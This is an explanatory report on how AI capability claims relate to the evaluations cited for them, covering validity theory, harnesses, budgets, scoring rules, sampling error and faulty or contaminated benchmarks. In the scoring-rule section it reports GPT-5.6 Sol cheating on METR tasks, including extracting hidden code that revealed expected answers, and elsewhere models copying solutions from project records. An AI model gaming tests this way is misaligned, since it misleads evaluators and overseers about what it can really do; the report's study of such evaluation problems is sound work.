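# Matching AI capability claims to the evaluations behind them

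## What a capability claim says and what an evaluation measures

An evaluation of an AI system is a procedure for finding out what the system does under stated conditions. An evaluator gives the system tasks, records the results and summarizes them as a number or a verdict. Companies, researchers and governments cite these findings to support capability claims, which are statements about what an AI system can do, how reliably, or with what effect. Some evaluations consist of exam questions that a program marks in minutes, while in others evaluators observe people doing their ordinary work. People often cite a number from one kind of evaluation to support a claim that only another kind could establish.

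In 2025 and 2026, results on similar systems seemed to contradict each other. Scores on coding tests rose, yet in a 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers took longer to do their work with AI tools than without them. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes how vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up statements), and researchers later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

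The coding results are compatible because they measure different things. A coding test records whether a system working alone produces a program that passes certain checks, while the trial recorded how long people took. The conflict in the legal case is real, and the vendors were wrong. They had inferred that their tools would not invent anything because the tools were designed to look up documents before answering.

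The rest of this report uses five terms. A *task* is a piece of work with a starting point and a condition for success, such as a bug report together with the code that contains the bug. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring answers. The *grader*, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, decides whether an answer counts as a success. The *score* summarises those decisions, usually as a percentage. The *system under test* is the model together with the tools, instructions, budget and safeguards it ran with. A model with a web browser and an hour of computing time is a different system under test from the same model answering in one go.

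Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reading a score as evidence of capability is an inference, because it presupposes some theory of what being capable means. People tend to read scores as direct measurements instead. The theory is obvious for a program that detects a rare disease, which should catch the disease when present and raise no false alarms. It is not obvious for a broad benchmark of "understanding and reasoning", where one question may draw on memory, command of language and several sorts of reasoning at once, so a higher score doesn't show which of them improved.

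### Six kinds of capability claim

The weakest claim is an *existence claim*, the claim that the system has done X at least once. One success is enough to support it, provided that someone has checked the result and recorded how much human help the system had. It doesn't tell readers how often the system succeeds, because a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts supports the claim as well as one that never fails. The number of attempts therefore matters to anyone who wants to make a stronger claim.

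A *rate claim* is a claim that the system does X at a given rate on given tasks. To support it, the evaluator has to count every attempt, know roughly how often the grader errs, and use enough tasks for a reasonably narrow confidence interval. The tasks are part of the claim because without them it would apply to a whole line of work, which the same evidence does not support.

A *comparative claim* is a claim that one system is better than another. To support it, an evaluation must test both systems on the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same grader. In one respect, a comparative claim is easier to support than a claim about a rate, because a fault that affects both systems equally doesn't change their order. For example, a grader that is too generous to both systems inflates their scores but may still rank them correctly.

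A *negative claim*, that the system cannot do X, is much harder to establish. A failed test shows only that the system did not do X in that set-up. The psychologist Samuel Messick illustrated this in 1975 with a dictated spelling test. A valid report that a pupil failed the test does not establish that the pupil is unable to spell, because the pupil may be deaf or inattentive. An AI system may fail because it lacks a tool, has poor instructions or a small budget, or refuses the task. Ruling out these explanations takes serious elicitation, meaning effort to get the model's best performance. Even then, the claim covers only the tools and budgets that the evaluators tried, and a single success would disprove it.

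*Trend claims* say that systems are improving at a given pace. They need measurements on the same scale at several dates, and the distances on that scale must be meaningful. Data that can establish which model is ahead may still leave the size of its lead uncertain, as Zhu (2026) shows in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores from 782 models to estimate how fast the price of AI services fell at constant quality. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones, and six of these showed a pattern consistent with contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. When Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale, the ranking of models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order). However, the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 under one statistical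 treatment and 0.51 under another, because the part of the fall that came from rising capability dropped to about half its former size. A third treatment gave a shift of only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The last kind is the *effect claim*, which is a claim that using the system changes an outcome, such as hours worked, defects shipped or patients treated. Supporting it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system, which usually means a comparison group. Even a high benchmark score does not provide that estimate.

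### Construct validity

Many claims name an ability, such as "reasoning" or "coding", that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call an assumed attribute like this a construct. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its makers or users say it measures.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea, and it compares construct validity with simpler ways of justifying a test. An employer who hires using a block-moving test cares only whether the score correlates with later job performance. If it does, the test has predictive validity. A teacher testing whether pupils can spell the words on a syllabus can draw a sample of those words, which gives the test content validity. Construct validation is needed when no outcome or list of tasks fully defines the quality being tested.

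In their worked example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but a claim that it measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over exams. The investigator then finds that the test correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-absence of these last two correlations is as important as the strong ones, because it makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

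In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. He named two ways scores can mislead. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, as a coding benchmark would if it contained only short puzzles. Scores may also reflect something irrelevant to the construct. A science test with heavy reading demands understates what poor readers know about science, and a reading test overstates the ability of pupils who already know the passage. Contamination is the AI equivalent of the familiar passage. Reynolds cites a review that documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks.

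Even good methods of checking construct validity can seem to give conflicting results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether four of the twelve benchmarks on a leaderboard, those that imitate paid professional work or the multi-step use of tools, measure anything beyond general ability. After an adjustment for the models' release dates, scores on the four did not move together as a separate factor. A second test compared how well several factors and a single general factor predict a model's score on a benchmark held out of the analysis. Using several factors gave modestly better predictions with linear statistical models, but the single factor did better with tree-based models.

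The conflict is smaller than it looks because several factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than one factor did. The leaderboard as a whole therefore contains more than one dimension, and none is specific to the work-like benchmarks. Anyone who calls such a benchmark valid should say which of these tests it passed.

### From a score to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, sets out a way to check validity step by step. The person who relies on a score writes out the inferences that lead from the test performance to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each. The four inferences are *scoring*, from what the system did to a score; *generalisation*, from the tasks tested to other tasks of the same kind; *extrapolation*, from test tasks to work outside the test; and *decision*, from expected performance to an action.

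In a hypothetical example, a company tests a coding system on 100 bugs from public open-source projects. Each bug comes with a clear written report, and the grader is a set of automated checks that fail before the repair and should pass after it. The system fixes 80 of the bugs, and the managers conclude that they can hand bug repair over to it.

Scoring fails if the checks are too loose. Suppose 15 of the 80 patches pass the checks but leave the fault in place, so the true count is 65. The 80% figure is then wrong, even if the bugs are a fair sample and resemble the company's own, and even if the managers' plan would be sensible for a system that really fixes 80%. Evidence for this link comes from inspecting the grader, for instance by having engineers read a sample of the patches that passed.

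Generalisation extends the result from these 100 bugs to others that the same selection procedure could have picked. If the bugs are a random sample, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either side of the 80%. Contamination is a worse problem. If the model was trained on the published repairs, all 80 of its patches may be correct, yet it may fix only 55 of the next 100 bugs from the same projects. Analysts classify contamination differently. Zhu, in the study of prices, counts signs of it against the scoring link, but in the bug example it fits better under generalisation because the grader made no mistake.

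More tasks do not cure every failure of this link. Reporting an average score fits what psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability, so over many tasks it cancels out. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI models do not behave this way. The wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding instructions push results in consistent directions, and they therefore add a term for each:

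φ = θ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + ε

A benchmark normally words each question only one way. Using a thousand bug reports written in the same house style would reduce ε but leave the wording term unchanged.

Even if the grading is accurate and a fresh set of 100 public bugs again yields 80 repairs, extrapolating to the company's bugs can fail. Those bugs arrive as one-line complaints from customers about old private code that has no automated checks, and the system fixes 40% of them. Reynolds explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any set of observations fits rival generalisations equally well. The 80 successes fit both "fixes software bugs" and "fixes well-described bugs in public code that has automated checks". Testing the system on a few dozen of the company's own bugs could show which description is right, but testing it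 on more public bugs cannot. When no such tests have been run, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, recommends limiting the inference to what the evidence supports.

The decision link can fail even if the system fixes exactly 80% of the company's bugs. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to fix a bug by hand and half an hour to check a patch from the system, and always spots a bad one. For 100 bugs, checking takes 50 hours and redoing the 20 failures takes another 20. Fixing all the bugs by hand would take 100 hours, so the company saves 30. If checking a patch takes 50 minutes, the total rises to about 103 hours and the company loses time. If the engineers skip the checking, 20 faulty patches go out to customers. The success rate is the same in all three cases, but they differ in the effort spent finding and repairing failures, which the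 benchmark didn't measure.

There is a further way to go wrong, in which every study is sound and the argument made from them is not. Reynolds writes it as a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and Warr means that an inference has enough evidence for its intended use. Enough evidence for each inference separately is not enough for combining them. Suppose a model's developer publishes the 80% figure for the model with a basic set of tools. Later it tries a product built on that model, with engineers reviewing every patch, and finds that fewer defects reach customers. The developer can rely on its own trial, but it cannot conclude that a model scoring 85% would cut defects further, because nothing has connected the benchmark score to the defects. Two studies can be combined only if they match in the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions,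 the outcome and the period, or if separate evidence connects them where they differ.

One objection is that this adds nothing to Kane, who already asked that the whole argument be coherent and complete. Reynolds grants that the older theory has room for the point. But Kane's warning that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies only if the links form a chain. With AI, that needs checking, because different parties commonly produce the studies and someone else assembles them afterwards.

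### What each type of evaluation can answer

The main types of evaluation provide evidence for different steps in the reasoning from a score to a decision. The table shows what each type measures and how readers tend to overinterpret its results.

| Type of evaluation | Question it answers | Unit | Comparison group | Common wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | What share of these tasks does the system complete? | A task | Other systems on the same tasks, sometimes people | The system can do the kind of work that the benchmark is named after |
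| Capability index (one score per model, combined statistically from many benchmarks) | Where does this model stand among other models? | A model | The other models on the scale | Ten more points mean the same gain in usefulness anywhere on the scale |
| Time horizon | At what length of task, in skilled-human time, does the predicted success rate equal 50%? | A task of known length | Skilled people, whose working times set the lengths | The system can work reliably on its own for that long |
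| Test built from paid work | How often do graders find the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's? | A finished piece of work | Professionals with the same assignment | The percentage is the share of the job that AI can take over |
| Randomised trial | How much does access to AI change people's results? | A person, team or task, assigned by lot | The same kind of people or tasks without access | The result holds for other people, other tools and later models |
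| Records of real use | What do people use AI for, and what happens when they do? | A conversation, a user or a firm | Often none | The recorded cases are typical, and AI caused the results |

A randomised trial inside a company measures the outcome the company cares about, so it avoids most of the inferences needed to predict that outcome from a benchmark score. However, its result depends on the people, tools and months it covered. A benchmark is easy to repeat on each new model, but it does not measure any such outcome.

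Published work relies heavily on measures of technical performance, which are cheaper than studies of users. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of 84 academic and industry papers found such measures in 83% of them, user-centred evaluation in 30%, and both in 15%. Readers checking a claim about a system's effect will therefore often find many performance scores but no study of the effect itself.

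## What exactly was tested: model, tools, budget and scoring rule

Most published evidence consists of performance scores. Each score measures the whole system tested, although leaderboards list it next to the model's name. That system includes the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. Changing the scaffold, the budget or the rule for counting successes can shift a score as much as switching to a new model.

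### The scaffold

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

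| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in both harness and effort, because the 62.7% comes from the Standard harness at max effort and the 99.9% from the other harness at high effort. With both at max effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and the higher-scoring run cost almost $9,000 less. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the other, so whether extra reasoning helps depends on the harness.

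OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

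The right harness depends on the claim. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with that interface. OpenAI prefers settings that match its own products, which is reasonable for a claim about what its customers get. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. OpenAI used the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared it with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large lead.

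A richer scaffold does not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that neither a more elaborate agent nor an offline library of mathematics papers improved accuracy over a basic agent on OEIS Open, a benchmark of unsolved conjectures. Other parts of the set-up can affect scores. Tests of customer-service agents often use a language model to play the customer, and *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which the choice of simulated customer changed success rates by up to nine percentage points.

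### The budget

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that it gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

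Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a cost of over $220,000, compared with two problems for roughly $20,000 in the benchmark run. The five solutions support the claim that Astra can solve those problems, but Epoch keeps 3% as the score because only the first run followed the fixed protocol and allows a comparison between models.

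Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that 17 problems had a solution from any source by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The sources did not share a common budget or number of attempts, so the count cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

Epoch metered the $300 limit at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. Attempts that reached the limit had therefore cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution because it had cost $405. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect, since the model's budget display showed about $160 when it had really spent $300, and it might have paced its work differently if it had seen the true figure.

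Some evaluators set a low budget on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, allows 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task in its suite of short cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what the best models can do. AISI keeps it because, without it, those models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it.

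### The scoring rule

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

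METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the task length at which predicted success is 50%, depended on how it scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

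Counting cheating attempts as failures estimates what the model completes by permitted means, although it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes estimates how often the model gets a passing mark by any means, which is of little use to someone who needs the work done. Excluding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative, since a model may cheat more often on tasks it cannot otherwise solve.

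METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the effect of the scoring rule can depend on the scaffold. Two of the estimates are far above 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above that length unreliable with this set of tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

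A percentage can also mislead readers who guess at the scoring rule. An ARC-AGI-3 score reflects how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, not just the share of games solved. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### One success or success every time

A success rate means different things depending on how many attempts the user can afford. Suppose a system solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore:

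1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of succeeding on all k attempts is:

p^k

With p = 0.5 and k = 4, the first formula gives 94% and the second gives 6%. Use of the first makes sense when one good result is enough and results are easy to check, such as when searching for a proof that software can verify. The second is better suited to work where each failure does damage, such as handling customers' refunds.

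In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts. If its success rate is 30%, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but less than a 3% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

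The result also depends on the simulation's conditions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the evaluators directed the model to attack and gave it network access, with no active defenders and no penalties for actions that would set off security alerts. On a defended network, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder, so the attempts might not be independent. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

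Both formulas also give wrong results when applied to an average over different tasks. On METR tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that p is 0.5 on each of the mixed tasks, so the average success rate is 50%. In four attempts, the system would succeed at least once on about 65% of the tasks and all four times on about 35%, whereas applying the formulas to the 50% average gives 94% and 6%.

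Results on the Erdős problems were uneven in the same way. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, while 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems produced no solution. Extra attempts help little on tasks the system can't do.

### Sampling error and claims to be the best

In the hypothetical bug-repair test, the system fixed 80 of 100 bugs. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is:

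√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 72% to 88%.

Related tasks widen this interval. If the 100 bugs come from ten projects, a model that handles one project's code well may fix all ten of its bugs, and those ten successes are not ten separate pieces of evidence. For groups of m tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance grows by a factor of:

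1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 100 bugs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 65% to 95%. FrontierMath Erdős has seven problems about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums all differ. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single insight might settle all seven, although they would find this surprising. Solving all seven would lift Astra's score from 3% to 13%.

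Repeating the same tasks does not solve this problem. METR runs each task six times, which averages out luck within a task but gives little information about how the system would do on other tasks. The uncertainty is especially large when a model solves some of the hardest tasks available. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

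A higher average is not enough to show that one model is the best. Suppose model A solves 84 of 100 tasks and model B solves 80. They have 72 solved tasks in common, A alone solves 12, and B alone solves 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time.

Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, proposes three checks for claims that one model outperforms another. The average lead should exceed a fifth of the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. The leader should win on more than 60% of tasks. The leader should stay ahead when any fifth of the tasks is removed, including the fifth most favourable to it. Oh compared up to 20 top models in pairs on each of ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check.

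On one of these benchmarks, an exam covering 57 subjects, failures were most common among the ten highest-ranked models, and using more subjects did not make them rarer. The thresholds are conventions, and a model that fails a check may still have the best average. But many readers take "state of the art" to mean that a model is better on most tasks and by a meaningful margin.

### Why a test usually gives a lower bound

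A system can fail because of its set-up, so evaluators' best result is usually a lower bound on what it could do with the best possible set-up, sampling luck aside. Elicitation, which means improving the set-up to draw out what the model can do, narrows the gap. METR first runs a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of test tasks and checks whether it had enough tokens. The separation matters because adjusting the scaffold on the test tasks could fit it to those particular tasks.

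AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how quickly a negative result can become outdated. In April the model could not complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak on industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. A newer version of the same model later completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

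The newer version also completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the older one. That difference could be luck, since two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The completions of the second simulation are firmer evidence, because they show that the model can do it. Performance was still improving at the budget limit of 100 million tokens, so even the newer results may understate what the model can do.

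FrontierMath Erdős may understate mathematical ability for a different reason. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, its ordinary written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

A test can also overstate what a system can do when the grader accepts work that does not complete the task, as would happen if METR counted Sol's cheating as success. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Contamination can have a similar effect.

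In other cases the score is accurate for the test but too high for the conditions in which people use the model. Evaluators may have a larger budget or a better scaffold than customers, or the test may leave out obstacles, as AISI's undefended network does. In the study of simulated customers, the simulations overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated them on hard ones. More elicitation does not correct an overstated score, and may raise it further by giving the model more chances to exploit a weak grader. Evaluators therefore have to inspect successful runs as well as failed ones. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search its runs for signs of cheating, and several human reviewers examine the suspicious runs before it settles the scores.

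## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Inspecting the runs can confirm that a system completed the tasks, but those tasks may still be poor evidence of the ability named in the benchmark's title. The review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Reynolds cites covers how benchmark makers handle this problem.

### How benchmark makers define and sample abilities

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 articles that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing had published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 specialists reviewed those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

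For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded which ability its makers wanted to measure, what tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school math word problems. Its makers want to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and count an answer as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability they were meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, because words such as "harmlessness" have many possible meanings. In total, about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none.

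The reviewers found that 12.3% of the benchmarks used only tasks drawn from material that was easy to obtain (convenience sampling), and another 27.0% used such material for some of their tasks. Convenient material can have peculiarities that distort the result. For example, students take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

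Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measures the ability it names, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Without such tests or estimates, readers have little way of knowing whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

These percentages are approximate. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

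Two benchmarks with the same label can test quite different things. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that covers more than 20 collections of benchmarks. Changing a query from programming in Python to programming in Go sharply reduced the number of relevant tasks, so a high "programming" score may mostly reflect skill in Python. Models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when the task was to complete a text on the same subject.

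*Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Scores on those questions cannot support either reassuring or alarming claims about these abilities.

A benchmark with a vague or overly broad name can still support a claim about a model's success rate on its tasks. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. People go wrong when they cite it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

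### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden automated tests. Programmers wrote those tests to check the original fix, so other correct solutions may fail them.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and discarded the unfair ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second check, made after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

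The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required some detail of the original solution. In one case the hidden tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features the description left out. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

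OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

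| Audit | Tasks in the benchmark | Tasks examined closely | Judged faulty | Share of tasks examined | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 70% | 27% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87% | 34% |

OpenAI's audit found that 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it covered were faulty, or 59.4%. OpenAI picked those problems because a model struggled with them, and a faulty test is one reason a model would struggle, so the 59.4% does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty. The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

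Some faults in SWE-bench Pro make tasks too easy. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common choice for the main fault was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. A model can also pass a faulty task, as the best score of 80.3% shows. That score amounts to 587 tasks, but only 482 remain without the 249 faulty ones, so at least 105 of the passes came from tasks that the engineers called broken. On those tasks, the model may have guessed a missing requirement, benefited from a weak test or known the original solution.

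Faults like these undermine claims about what models cannot do, since an unsolved problem may have no fair solution. They also make exact success rates and small leads unreliable, though large differences are more reliable. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even if every faulty task had gone from failure to success, those tasks would account for only 34 points, leaving 23 points from tasks the engineers had not marked as faulty. Still, passing the tests does not show that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

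### Contamination

Something other than better programming could explain those 23 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Evaluators can prevent this by removing the records. Contamination is harder to deal with because the model has already seen the answers during training.

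To look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each problem and its solution, and could use up to 15 turns to draw out memorized details from the other model. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or specific details of the problem description. Gemini gave details of the fix, including the line numbers, when given only a problem's ID. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

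GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the top score had gained in the previous six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, though, and OpenAI did not measure how much contamination raised any model's score.

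A better way to measure the effect is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K and found significant drops. They also describe a subtler problem that can arise even if no answers leak. Developers who keep choosing the training methods that do best on a popular benchmark gradually fit their models to its particular tasks.

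Contamination undermines claims about how often a model would succeed on new tasks, and comparisons between models that have seen different amounts of the test. It also distorts trends, because a popular benchmark's answers spread over time. A contaminated result can still show that a model can produce a working solution to a particular problem, though the model may have done so from memory. The overall ranking of models can also remain the same, as it did in Zhu's study of prices.

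Keeping some tasks private reduces the risk that models are trained on them. Benchmark makers can also put a unique marker, known as a canary string, in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. This works only if developers do the filtering.

### Wrong problems and answers

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems by expert mathematicians. Its makers protect the problems by keeping them unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's results page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

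The share of problems found to have errors was higher after human reviewers had gone through the collection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru. The errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest.

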